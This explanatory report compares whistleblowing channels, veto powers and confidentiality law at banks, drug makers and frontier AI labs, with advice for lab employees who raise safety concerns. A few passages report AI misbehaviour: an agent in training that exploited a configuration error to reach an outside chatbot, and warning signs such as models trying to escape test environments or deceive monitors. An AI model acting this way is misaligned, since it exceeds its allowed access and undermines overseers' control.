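In a 2020 study, Eugene Soltes of Harvard Business School contacted the hotlines of nearly 250 companies with questions about four kinds of alleged misconduct. About a fifth had a fault that would hinder a real report, such as a disconnected phone line or a broken email address. Soltes could not observe whether the companies would have investigated honestly. An employee can test their own company's hotline by sending a harmless question about the policy and timing the reply.

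Neither study measures the risk to the person reporting. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports insiders, cites research on this risk in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). In that research, people who had reported inside their company brought more than nine in ten of the retaliation cases against companies under federal law. Most whistleblowers start inside, so they would bring most of the cases even if reporting to a regulator were equally dangerous. The figure is therefore not by itself a reason to avoid internal channels. AIWI's advice to see an independent lawyer before raising a serious concern is sound whether or not internal reporting is riskier.

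### Barclays and HBOS

In June 2016 Barclays received anonymous letters criticising a senior banker it had recently hired and questioning what its chief executive, Jes Staley, had known about him. Staley considered the letters an unfair attack and asked the bank's security team to find out who had written them. Colleagues told him this was inappropriate, and the search stopped. The next month he asked again, mistakenly believing he now had clearance. The security team got help from an American law enforcement agency but never identified the author.

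The board learned of the search in early 2017, after an employee raised concerns about it. In May 2018 the two British bank regulators fined Staley £642,430 for failing to act with due skill, care and diligence. They found that he had a conflict of interest and should have kept his distance, but he stayed in his job. That December New York's financial regulator fined the bank $15 million.

Barclays had a whistleblowing team and a written policy, and British rules had required it to have a whistleblowing champion since March 2016. These did not stop the chief executive from ordering the security department to identify the author of an anonymous letter. An AI lab's security staff can search chat logs, document access records and badge data, so a determined executive could probably identify an author faster than Barclays could in 2016.

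Paul Moore, the head of regulatory risk at the British bank HBOS, told the board in 2004 that the bank's controls had not kept up with its sales culture. That November the chief executive, James Crosby, dismissed him. Moore said his replacement was a sales manager who had never worked in risk management. Crosby described the change as part of a reorganisation. HBOS asked KPMG, which was already its auditor, to examine Moore's allegations, and KPMG rejected them. The bank settled with Moore in 2005 on terms that kept him quiet until he gave evidence to Parliament in 2009, after the government had rescued HBOS.

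Moore had warned chiefly about sales to ordinary customers, while a parliamentary inquiry in 2013 blamed the collapse mainly on corporate lending, overseas expansion and risky investments. But the board still lost the manager whose job was to challenge the bank's growth, and then relied on a firm that would have embarrassed itself by finding the controls were poor.

### California's channel for AI labs

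The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, is the first American law to require an internal channel for warnings about AI. Large frontier developers must provide "a reasonable internal process" through which covered employees can anonymously report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law's transparency rules. Covered employees are those responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents. The company must send the person who made the report a monthly update on its investigation and any action it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors.

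On paper, this is stronger in some ways than section 301 of Sarbanes-Oxley, which doesn't entitle the employee to any update. The Institute for Law & AI considers the quarterly report the channel's most important feature because it lets the board see what worries employees and how the company responds.

The law is weaker on who controls the investigation. If a covered employee accuses an officer or director, the section no longer requires the company to share the report with that person, but doesn't forbid it either. The company can choose any investigator, including someone who works for the accused, and has no deadline for finishing. It could comply for a year by reporting each month that the investigation is still in progress.

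An employee can also be entitled to use the channel without being protected from retaliation for using it. The Institute for Law & AI points out that the channel is open to any covered employee who acts in good faith, whereas the ban on retaliation requires reasonable cause to believe the report. Someone who reports a sincere but poorly founded fear, and whose name then leaks, may have no claim under the new section. The institute adds that California's fine for violating whistleblower protections is at most $10,000, compared with $1 million for breaking SB 53's other rules.

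### OpenAI's two procedures

OpenAI was the first frontier lab to publish its whistleblowing policy, in October 2024, after the row over its exit agreements. A writer in Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* wondered how much of it was public relations. On 12 January 2026, OpenAI replaced the three-page policy with its thirteen-page *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). The new policy applies to employees, contractors and others who work for OpenAI, and states that they may go to an outside authority at any time without telling the company.

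OpenAI employees can use an anonymous "Integrity Line", which the compliance team manages. The next steps depend on whether the company treats the report as misconduct or as an AI safety concern.

| | Misconduct | AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| First reply | OpenAI aims for two business days | No stated deadline |
| Who handles it | An investigation team, after a check for conflicts of interest | The compliance team, with subject experts |
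| What they decide | Whether someone broke the law or company policy | Whether the right people are deciding on sufficient information |
| What the employee hears | Normally an update within 30 days, and as much of the outcome as privacy and legal duties allow | That the review has ended |
| Who may learn of it at the top | The board's Audit Committee | Senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee |

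OpenAI states that the review of a safety concern is not a formal investigation. One argument for this is that two researchers can disagree about whether a safeguard is good enough without either having done anything wrong, and a fraud investigator could not settle the question. The procedure also gives employees who contest a lawful decision a possible route to a board committee, which few banks or drug companies offer. But compliance can close the matter by finding that the appropriate people were involved in the decision, even if the decision was bad.

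The same facts can fall under both procedures. OpenAI lists failing to comply with its Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks, as an example of a safety concern. But violations of law count as misconduct, and SB 53 makes it illegal for a large developer to violate its published frontier framework. An employee who reports a skipped test should therefore cite the legal duty as well as the danger, and ask for a misconduct investigation.

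AIWI called OpenAI's new policy the most comprehensive of any frontier lab's. AIWI found that OpenAI had at least partly addressed eight of its thirteen recommendations, including a larger role for the compliance team in place of the legal team. But it found no commitment to SB 53's monthly updates or quarterly reports to directors, no right of appeal, and little evidence of how independent the compliance team is. OpenAI may do these things without having written them down.

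Employees have since had more reason to be cautious. OpenAI said that the three safety researchers it fired in the autumn had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures, which they dispute. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026) reports that one of them, Jasmine Wang, said she had accidentally opened an executive's email, which an IT error had left accessible to her, and had reported it within minutes. Another, Mikita Balesni, says he was told that the company no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. Koch leads AIWI and wrote the article with two others, including Alex Turner, so it makes the case for one side. Even so, if colleagues believe that Wang lost her job after promptly reporting her own mistake, they will be slower to report theirs.

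### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic was the second lab to publish a policy, but its version is much narrower. According to AIWI, it covers only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's safety framework, and leaves other violations to policies that the company had not made public. Anthropic uses NAVEX for anonymous reports, and research partners and outside evaluators also seem able to use the channel, although SB 53 does not require this. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* also describes an emergency system for reporting harmful uses of its services and a general forum for suggesting safety improvements.

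Under Anthropic's 2024 framework, anonymous reports were to go to its Responsible Scaling Officer, with a way to reach the board if a report concerned that officer's conduct. This exception is necessary but may be too narrow. The officer is in charge of carrying out the framework, so a report that the company has broken it will often reflect on the officer's work even if it names nobody.

Google DeepMind had not published its own policy when AIWI reviewed the field in January 2026. Google's public Code of Conduct lists places to take a concern and forbids retaliation, including against its extended workforce. In a survey for the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), Google said employees should receive an acknowledgement within 7 days, an update within 30 and an outcome within 90. If the company misses these deadlines, which are much firmer than any OpenAI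 has published, the employee may escalate internally and to regulators. These would be among the best terms at any lab, but outsiders cannot read the internal policy that contains them. A DeepMind employee should find the policy and record its date and version before relying on it.

### The campaign to publish policies and results

In July 2025 AIWI began a campaign called Publish Your Policies, which has more than 35 signatories. It asks frontier labs to publish their whistleblowing policies, and then data on how well the systems work. That month the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) gave OpenAI's policy an average score of 3.56, Anthropic's 2.44 and Google DeepMind's 1.54. The international standard for whistleblowing systems, ISO 37002, scored 8.35. The scores predate the current OpenAI and Anthropic policies and partly reflect secrecy,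 since a rater can give little credit to a policy that nobody outside the company has seen.

The campaign has had more success with policies than with data. AIWI found nothing in OpenAI's 2026 policy about measuring how well the reporting system works or telling the board, staff or public how it is used. Useful figures would include the number of reports, how many the company confirmed, how long cases took and how many people later complained of retaliation.

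Such figures could identify someone on a small safety team, but a lab could mostly prevent this by publishing yearly totals and grouping rare categories together. A greater difficulty is that readers may take a high number of reports as evidence that a company is dangerous, when Stubben and Welch's results suggest that it is more often a good sign. A company can also easily shorten the time it takes to close cases by not investigating them properly.

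### Signs that a channel is not working

Before reporting, or soon afterwards, an employee can ask who will investigate, whom that person reports to and when to expect an answer. It is best to ask in writing. Several things should then cause concern:

- Nobody replies. The EU's whistleblower directive gives companies seven days to acknowledge a report and, in general, three months after that to give feedback. In California, a large developer that fails to send a covered employee the monthly update is breaking state law, which is itself something an employee can report to the attorney general.
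- The company will not name the investigator, or the investigator works for someone the report accuses. Ganz and Koch recommend a channel that is independent of both executives and the legal team, ideally under the board.
- The accused person sees the report, chooses the investigator or asks who wrote it, as Staley did.
- The investigator closes the case without reading the records or speaking to the witnesses that the employee named.
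- The company starts to examine the employee instead. Former Wells Fargo staff said the bank fired them after they called its ethics line about fake accounts.
- The directors have never heard of the report, although a quarterly summary should have reached them.

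## Jobs with the power to stop a release

An employee who uses an internal channel is asking someone else to act. But drug law sometimes requires a particular person to decide whether a product may go ahead, and the product can't be released unless that person signs. This is stop authority, a job holder's formal power to block a product, batch, trial or release.

Two jobs in the drug industry carry the power to stop a release. A clinical trial's monitoring board can only recommend stopping the trial, but its recommendation is usually followed.

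| Post | Who appoints it | What it signs | What its members risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality unit (US) | The manufacturer | Approval or rejection of each batch | Dismissal and, rarely, prosecution |
| Qualified Person (EU) | The manufacturer, from people with legally required qualifications | A certificate for each batch | Suspension from the role, and penalties under national law |
| Trial monitoring board | Usually the company or institute running the trial, from outside its staff | A recommendation to continue, change or stop | Mainly their reputation |

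### People who can reject a batch

Every factory that makes finished medicines for the American market must have a quality control unit. The federal regulation *Responsibilities of quality control unit* (eCFR) gives this unit "the responsibility and authority to approve or reject" ingredients, packaging, labels and finished drugs. The unit also approves the specifications, the written limits on qualities such as strength and purity. If a specification requires a tablet to contain 95% to 105% of the labelled dose and the samples contain 91%, the unit must reject the batch.

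Shipping drugs made in ways that break these rules is a federal crime, so a plant manager who overrides the unit exposes the company to prosecution. But the rule doesn't specify whom the unit's head reports to, and it doesn't stop the company from replacing that person.

Some companies ignore the quality unit. FDAnews reproduces an inspection finding that someone outside the unit had released a batch of lidocaine cream. The same person had approved the batch's manufacturing and quality records, and the company's written procedure left out the unit's power to reject anything. For many years, failures to write down or follow the unit's procedures have been among the faults FDA inspectors cite most often.

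In 2002 Cheryl Eckard, a quality manager at GlaxoSmithKline, led a team sent to fix a factory in Cidra, Puerto Rico, where different drugs had ended up in the same bottles. She urged the company to stop shipping, but it continued, even though the factory had a quality unit with the legal power to reject those batches throughout. The company laid her off in 2003. In 2010 GlaxoSmithKline agreed to pay $750 million and a subsidiary pleaded guilty.

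In the European Union, a drug manufacturer must always have at least one Qualified Person, a named individual who normally needs a degree in a subject such as pharmacy or chemistry and two years' experience in drug manufacturing. Before the company can sell a batch, the Qualified Person must certify in a register that the batch complies with the law and the terms of the medicine's approval. The company chooses and pays this person, but must tell the regulator immediately if it replaces them unexpectedly, which makes it harder to quietly remove someone who refuses to sign.

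An AI lab could copy this last rule without settling any technical question. It could promise to tell its board and California's attorney general within a day of removing whoever approves its releases.

Manufacturers don't have to publish how many batches they reject, so outsiders can't tell how often quality staff block a release. A low number would be hard to interpret anyway, because the factory might make few bad batches or the quality staff might be reluctant to reject them.

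### Boards that can recommend stopping a trial

In many drug trials, the patients, their doctors and the company don't know who is receiving the drug and who a placebo. A data monitoring committee, usually a few outside doctors and a statistician, sees the results for each group while the trial is running and recommends whether to continue. The company makes the final decision, but if it overruled the committee and patients died, it would struggle to defend itself to regulators or a jury. American regulations require such a committee only for certain emergency research, though the FDA recommends one for many large trials.

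In December 2006 the board monitoring a trial of torcetrapib, a Pfizer heart drug, reported that 82 patients taking it had died, compared with 51 in the other group. Pfizer, which had spent about $800 million on the drug, stopped the trial and abandoned torcetrapib almost immediately.

Such stops are unusual. In a 2014 study of 1,017 trials in Switzerland, Germany and Canada, Benjamin Kasenda and colleagues found that a quarter had ended early, most often because too few patients joined.

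### Executives who are liable for what they failed to prevent

American drug law also puts pressure on executives, who can be guilty of a misdemeanour without knowing of a violation if they had the authority to prevent or correct it and failed to. An executive who was powerless to prevent the violation has a defence. Lawyers call this rule the Park doctrine, after John Park, the president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors found rats in the company's Baltimore food warehouse, a problem Park had delegated to others. In 1975 the Supreme Court upheld his conviction and $250 fine under the statute, which covers food as well as drugs. The maximum sentence is a year in prison, and the government can also bar a convicted executive from work paid for by public health programmes.

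Prosecutors rarely use the doctrine, and when they do, they usually have evidence of more than inattention. In 2011 Marc Hermelin, the former chief executive of KV Pharmaceutical, received 30 days in jail after the company sold oversized morphine tablets. Three executives of Purdue Frederick pleaded guilty in 2007 over the misleading marketing of the painkiller OxyContin and paid a total of $34.5 million, but did not go to prison. There is little evidence on whether the threat of prosecution makes other executives more careful.

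No equivalent exists for AI. SB 53's fines apply to the developer, so a lab's chief executive who ignores a safety lead's warning faces no personal penalty under that law.

### Signatures and named managers in finance

Banks have no close equivalent of the quality unit, but in some finance jobs the company needs the employee's signature. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, the chief executive and finance chief of a public company must certify each quarterly and annual report. Wilfully certifying a false one can bring up to 20 years in prison. In August 2002 Weston Smith, finance chief of the hospital company HealthSouth, resisted certifying accounts he knew were false. He eventually signed, but went to prosecutors the following March and pleaded guilty. A jury acquitted the chief executive, Richard Scrushy, in 2005.

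Britain's Senior Managers Regime has applied to banks since March 2016. Regulators must approve senior managers before they start, and each manager has a written statement of their responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can fine or ban the manager, provided they can show that the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. Parliament had planned to make managers prove that they had acted reasonably, but dropped this before the regime began.

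A regulator has used the regime to penalize someone for his part in a decision much like an AI release. In April 2018 the bank TSB moved 5.2 million customers to a new computer system, and up to 1.9 million of them lost access to their accounts. Five years later the regulator fined Carlos Abarca, the bank's former chief information officer, £81,620 for not obtaining enough assurance that the supplier was ready to run the system. A similar rule at an AI lab would make a named person answer for the evidence behind a release, even if others had approved the release.

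Such fines are rare. In a 2020 evaluation by one of the two bank regulators, about 95% of the firms surveyed said the regime had improved individual behaviour. This is weak evidence because the firms were answering their own supervisor. Personal liability may also encourage managers to collect reassuring paperwork.

### Who can say no at OpenAI

At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on a model's dangerous abilities and the safeguards against them. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair. The group has less formal power than the quality unit in a drug factory. It makes recommendations, but the chief executive or someone they designate makes the final decision. Leadership can also decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster".

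Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and of the group's recommendation, with some limits for highly sensitive information. Anyone thinking of contesting a release should ask for this summary first, because it may show that leadership overruled its own advisers.

The board of OpenAI's parent nonprofit has stronger powers. Its Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Delaware's attorney general obtained a commitment about the committee in October 2025 in return for not opposing the company's restructuring. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, may not sit on the board of the business. On safety and security questions, the directors of the business may consider only the mission, not shareholders' interests.

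In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had opposed the restructuring, called the result a substantial improvement on OpenAI's first proposal. But according to *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era*, former OpenAI employee Page Hedley pointed out that the nonprofit's directors were mostly overseeing themselves, because the nonprofit and company boards were then identical except for Kolter. OpenAI promised that within a year at least two directors would sit only on the nonprofit's board. That deadline passed in October 2026.

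These commitments have some legal force because Delaware's attorney general represents the public, which is the nonprofit's beneficiary. An OpenAI employee cannot enforce them but can tell the attorney general if the company withholds information from the committee.

### OpenAI's two pauses and the model it held back

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped some of its work. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons: the Hugging Face break-in, and early evidence that its coming model, Astra, might reach the highest level of cyber risk in its Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company had paused two weeks of training meant to prepare models for release, and was still holding back its largest planned run of that type. The company was also rewriting the framework.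 On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached the highest level and would need stronger safeguards.

The second pause followed an incident on 20 September, when an AI agent that OpenAI was training found a configuration error and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), monitors noticed within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but staff took two and a half hours to stop the work. OpenAI then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

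The company has since built a "Control Room" that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. That removes a technical delay, but most of the two and a half hours passed after someone had started looking at the problem. Staff therefore need to know in advance who may give the order and whether a night-shift engineer can give it without calling an executive.

OpenAI has also held models back because they did not yet meet its safety standards. One was GPT-6.1 Astra, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). The company accepts that requiring stronger evidence slows releases.

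These decisions are evidence that a lab under commercial pressure will sometimes stop. But OpenAI has presented all three as its own choices, and two followed visible security failures. They don't show that one worried employee could have caused a pause before anything went wrong.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divided a model's life into research, use by employees and release to outsiders. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolating and monitoring the model. Once employees can use it with access to the internet, internal messages and source code, the company relies more on the model behaving well, so it tests for that first. Outside parties test the most capable models before public release. 日本時事新聞 reports that the Safety Advisory Group may examine decisions at each stage, and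 the Safety and Security Committee oversees them.

The earlier reviews matter because a model can do harm before its release, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. A drug company needs the FDA's permission at similar points, but OpenAI makes each of these decisions itself.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's 2024 framework required both the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive to approve a model's safeguards before the company went ahead, and to inform the board. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees own no shares in the company, chooses most of the board's directors. The framework gave the officer a real say in the decision, but the officer works for the chief executive, and no law requires the post to exist.

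In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the framework and dropped its promise to unilaterally stop training whenever its safeguards fell short. SB 53 allows such changes if the company publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A drug maker, by contrast, must go to the FDA before loosening the limits in an approved medicine's specification.

Google DeepMind relies on committees. Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model that reaches a dangerous level of ability can go on general release only after a corporate governance body, such as a council of senior DeepMind staff, accepts the written case that it is safe. These bodies answer to the management of DeepMind and Google, and have no outside guarantee like OpenAI's commitment to Delaware.

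### What the law adds

No American law requires an AI lab to give any employee a veto over a release. Under the EU's Code of Practice, all three companies should assign responsibility for managing and overseeing serious risks, but each company keeps the final decision. The AI Act lets the European Commission order a company to restrict or withdraw a dangerous model.

California law gives some support to an employee who refuses to approve a release, because Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code protects people who refuse to take part in illegal activity. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published to comply with SB 53, OpenAI says it will not deploy a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels. Since breaking the framework would be illegal, a safety lead who refused to approve such a release could claim protection. The company would reply that the risks were acceptable, and the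 framework leaves it a lot of room to argue this.

### A batch has a specification and a model does not

A Qualified Person compares test results with limits that a regulator has already accepted. AI companies have safety frameworks instead. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, these typically include commitments to stop deployment or development if dangerous abilities appear before adequate protections do. But what such a commitment requires depends on what counts as "adequate". OpenAI uses "holistic judgment" to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, and it describes most of its risk levels for loss of control over a model as exploratory.

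Competition can also change the standard. If another company releases a dangerous model without comparable protections, the Preparedness Framework lets OpenAI lower its own safeguards, as long as it announces the change, stays more protective than that competitor and doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. A drug manufacturer's quality unit could not approve weak tablets on the grounds that another factory was selling weaker ones.

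It is just as unclear when work should resume. *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause*, a post on the Alignment Forum, found no solid framework for what must be true before a company restarts. Companies promise to reduce risk to an "acceptable level" without defining that level. According to the post, the closest proposal is a scheme by Alaga and Schuett, which would set a stricter standard for resuming than for stopping but does not define what counts as adequate for each dangerous ability.

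Trial monitoring boards have long judged drugs without a specification for what counts as safe. They are a precedent for giving a safety officer at an AI company a veto, even though the company could object that the officer would only be imposing a personal opinion. In the 1980s doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, expecting them to prevent deaths. In April 1989 the board of a large American trial recommended stopping two of these drugs. Of the 730 patients taking them, 56 had died, compared with 22 of 725 on a placebo.

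To make such decisions defensible, boards agree in writing before the trial starts how often they will look at the data and roughly how large a difference would justify stopping. The difference must be larger early in the trial, when there have been few deaths and chance can easily split them unevenly between the groups. The board may depart from these limits but has to explain why.

This method still depends on who sits on the board. In November 1999, the board for a trial of Merck's painkiller Vioxx saw that 79 patients on Vioxx had suffered serious heart problems or died, compared with 41 on another painkiller. The board let the trial continue, partly because the other drug might have been protecting the heart. Its chair owned Merck shares. Merck withdrew Vioxx in 2004 after a later trial confirmed the danger.

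A trial board can also count deaths and compare them between groups, which an AI lab cannot do. A lab deciding whether to continue training may be trying to prevent a disaster that has never happened. But it can count warning signs, such as a model's attempts to escape a test environment or deceive a monitor. Before a training run, the lab could agree which signs would stop the run, who would examine them and what evidence would allow training to restart.

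OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that companies should have to document the safety of a frontier reinforcement-learning run before continuing it. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are low enough. OpenAI admits that it can't yet make one as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has more formal power than a trial board, because it can order a halt. But a trial board sees the raw results at scheduled meetings. Under the Preparedness Framework, the committee has "visibility into processes" and can ask for reports, so it may not learn of a problem until someone at the company decides to mention it.

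## Confidentiality agreements and taking evidence

An employee usually needs evidence to convince a board, a regulator or a lawyer that something is wrong, and most of that evidence belongs to the company. Employees of AI labs also sign confidentiality agreements that cover nearly everything they learn at work. These agreements are generally valid, but American law makes exceptions for reports to particular people. An engineer may be free to give the SEC a document that would get them fired if they sent it to a friend at another lab.

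### The SEC's rule against silencing whistleblowers

In 2011 the SEC adopted Rule 21F-17, which forbids anyone to impede a person from telling SEC staff about a possible violation of securities law. A company breaks the rule if it enforces, or threatens to enforce, a confidentiality agreement to stop such a report.

The first case, in April 2015, concerned KBR, an engineering company in Houston. When KBR investigated complaints internally, it had witnesses sign a statement that they could lose their jobs for discussing the interview without the legal department's permission. The SEC fined KBR $130,000 because the wording could discourage people from reporting, although it knew of nobody who had been deterred. KBR added a sentence telling employees that they needed no permission to contact the government.

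Later penalties were much larger. In January 2024 J.P. Morgan Securities agreed to pay $18 million over its confidentiality agreements with clients. From 2020 to 2023, it had asked clients who received more than $1,000 in settlement of a complaint to sign an agreement keeping the matter secret, and at least 362 did. The agreements allowed clients to answer the SEC's questions but not to approach the SEC themselves.

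A case from September 2023 is closer to what happened at OpenAI. The hedge fund D. E. Shaw paid $10 million, partly because it had withheld departing employees' deferred compensation until they declared that they had filed no complaint with any government agency.

### Which finance rules reach a private lab

Rule 21F-17 applies to private companies too. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 because its severance agreements made employees give up any whistleblower award. Private labs also sell shares to investors, so securities fraud laws cover what they tell those investors about safety.

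Most of Sarbanes-Oxley, including its ban on retaliation, applies to a lab only once it sells shares to the public. Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195* (2026) that Anthropic's public offering was due on 19 November 2026.

The SEC's rule has two large gaps for AI employees. It covers only reports to the SEC about securities law, and only the SEC can enforce it. California law fills part of the first gap. Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code forbids company rules that prevent any employee from reporting a violation of law to a government agency. SB 53 forbids contracts that prevent a covered employee from reporting a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general or a federal authority.

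### OpenAI's 2024 exit agreements

On 17 May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI was asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Those who refused to sign could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Bullock and Arnold point out that the agreement would have covered even criticism based on public facts.

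Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who worked on AI governance, had resigned in April because he no longer trusted OpenAI to act responsibly as its systems became more powerful. He refused to sign, even though he expected to lose his equity, which was worth about $1.7 million, or roughly 85% of his family's wealth.

The day after the report, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he was embarrassed and had not known about the clause. Vox then published the founding documents of the company that held employees' equity, which bore Altman's signature, dated April 2023. The documents gave that company broad power to take equity back.

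The documents also showed that OpenAI could exclude former employees from the occasional sales where staff can sell their equity for cash. Being excluded can hurt almost as much as losing the equity, because a private company's shares can't be sold on a stock market. An employee who checks only whether the company can cancel their shares may miss this risk.

On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not, whether or not they had signed. It released them from the ban on criticizing the company unless the company had also promised not to criticize them. Kokotajlo kept his equity, and two weeks later he co-signed the "Right to Warn" letter.

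That July the *Washington Post* reported that whistleblowers had complained to the SEC about OpenAI's agreements. They alleged that the agreements made no exception for reports to the SEC, required the company's consent before an employee gave confidential information to the authorities, and made employees give up whistleblower awards. OpenAI replied that its policies protected employees' right to make legally protected disclosures. According to Longterm Wiki's summary, Senator Chuck Grassley then asked the company for records of its changes to the agreements, of employees' requests to disclose information and of any SEC investigation. In 2025 his office was still saying that restrictive agreements at AI companies deterred people who wanted to inform Congress.

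The complaint focused on the part of the agreements that the SEC could act on. A lifelong ban on public criticism doesn't break Rule 21F-17 as long as it leaves people free to go to the SEC. OpenAI dropped its ban because of publicity and staff anger, and Bullock and Arnold note that its promise left other labs legally free to propose similar terms. They also argue that the threat of a lawsuit can keep people quiet even if the company would lose. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would make any contract that waives its protections unenforceable, but it would not stop a lab from asking a departing researcher to stay silent in public about dangers in general.

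Some OpenAI employees had only a week to sign their exit agreements. Anyone leaving a lab should ask for more time, find out what happens to their equity if they refuse to sign, and have a lawyer read both the agreement and the equity plan.

### The immunity for trade secrets

A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A lab's training methods and model weights usually qualify. A person who discloses one can be sued and, in serious cases, prosecuted.

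Since 2016, a federal law, 18 U.S.C. 1833(b), has given people immunity from criminal and civil liability under trade-secret law for certain disclosures. It covers disclosures made in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law, and disclosures in court filings that the public cannot see. A company that leaves this immunity out of its confidentiality agreements cannot recover extra damages or legal fees from an employee it sues for taking trade secrets, so employees can expect to find a paragraph about it in their contracts.

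The immunity doesn't cover breaking into a system to get the information, or disclosing it to journalists or outside safety researchers. It also requires a suspected violation of the law. In California, SB 53 lets a covered employee warn the attorney general about some dangers that break no rule, but the federal immunity doesn't clearly apply to trade secrets in such a warning. The employee can reduce the legal risk by describing the danger without the underlying method, or by explaining which law the company may also have broken.

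Immunity does not stop a company from suing. In 2016 the insurer Unum sued Timothy Loftus, a director, after its cameras recorded him carrying boxes of documents out of the building. Loftus said he had given them to his lawyer in order to report wrongdoing. A federal judge in Massachusetts refused to dismiss the case because Loftus had not yet shown what the documents were or how he meant to use them. The judge also ordered him to return them.

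### How courts judge employees who take documents

No American law gives employees a general right to copy company documents as evidence. They can normally keep their own contract, equity papers and performance reviews. For anything else, courts weigh the employee's reasons against the company's interest in confidentiality.

A federal appeals court set out an influential version of this test in 2008, in a case between an employee named Niswander and the Cincinnati Insurance Company. It considered six things:

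- how the employee got the documents;
- whom they gave them to;
- what the documents contained;
- why they handed them over;
- what the company's privacy policy said;
- whether they could have preserved the evidence without breaking that policy.

Niswander gave customers' claim files to her lawyers for a lawsuit about unequal pay. The files had nothing to do with pay, and the court ruled for the company.

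How much an employee takes also matters. Mary Cafasso, who worked for a General Dynamics subsidiary, suspected fraud against the government. When she learned that her job was ending, she copied nearly 11 gigabytes of files, including privileged legal messages and other companies' secrets. In 2011 the federal appeals court that covers California held that she had broken her confidentiality agreement. The judges saw some merit in an exception for whistleblowers, but held that it would not excuse copying so much without selecting what was relevant.

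Charles Erhart, an internal auditor at the San Diego bank BofI, did better. He took documents about suspected violations that he reported to regulators, and the bank sued him. Although Erhart had emailed one file to his mother for safekeeping, the court refused in 2017 to rule out his defence that public policy protects a whistleblower who takes documents reasonably necessary to support a report. In 2022 a jury awarded him $1.5 million in his own case against the bank.

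Erhart had a regulator to report to and could connect his documents to particular suspected violations. An evaluator at an AI lab should likewise take only documents that bear on a specific concern. If the concern is that the company deleted failed safety tests, the most useful evidence may be a two-page results table and the message ordering the deletion. A regulator does not need the model's weights to investigate this, and nobody should take them. It is often safest to copy nothing and write down the date, the test's ID number and where the company stores the log, so that an official can demand the original.

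### The dismissals of Korbak, Wang and Balesni

The *Wall Street Journal* reported on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. A week later, the three published their letter to the company's oversight bodies. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that OpenAI responded the next day, saying it had fired them for a "breach of trust" after finding that they had violated clear policies on sensitive information. The company denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out.

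OpenAI told reporters that each of the three had broken its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026)). It has not said publicly what information they mishandled. The researchers have described the reasons they were given and their answers to them.

| Researcher | Reason the researcher heard | The researcher's answer |
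|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, the evaluator investigating the Hugging Face break-in | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI was still writing the rules for the investigation |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He shared no company intellectual property, consulted his managers and removed sensitive details |
| Wang | Opening an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, and she had asked the IT department to remove it |

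Korbak says OpenAI gave him the reason for his firing only in conversation, with no details of what he had said or when (Forlini 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). Korbak and colleagues add that staff were spreading a rumour about a board-level memo, which the company had never raised with them. They deny leaking a story to The Information about model designs that would be harder to monitor, and argue that the leak damaged their own efforts to get companies to agree limits on such designs.

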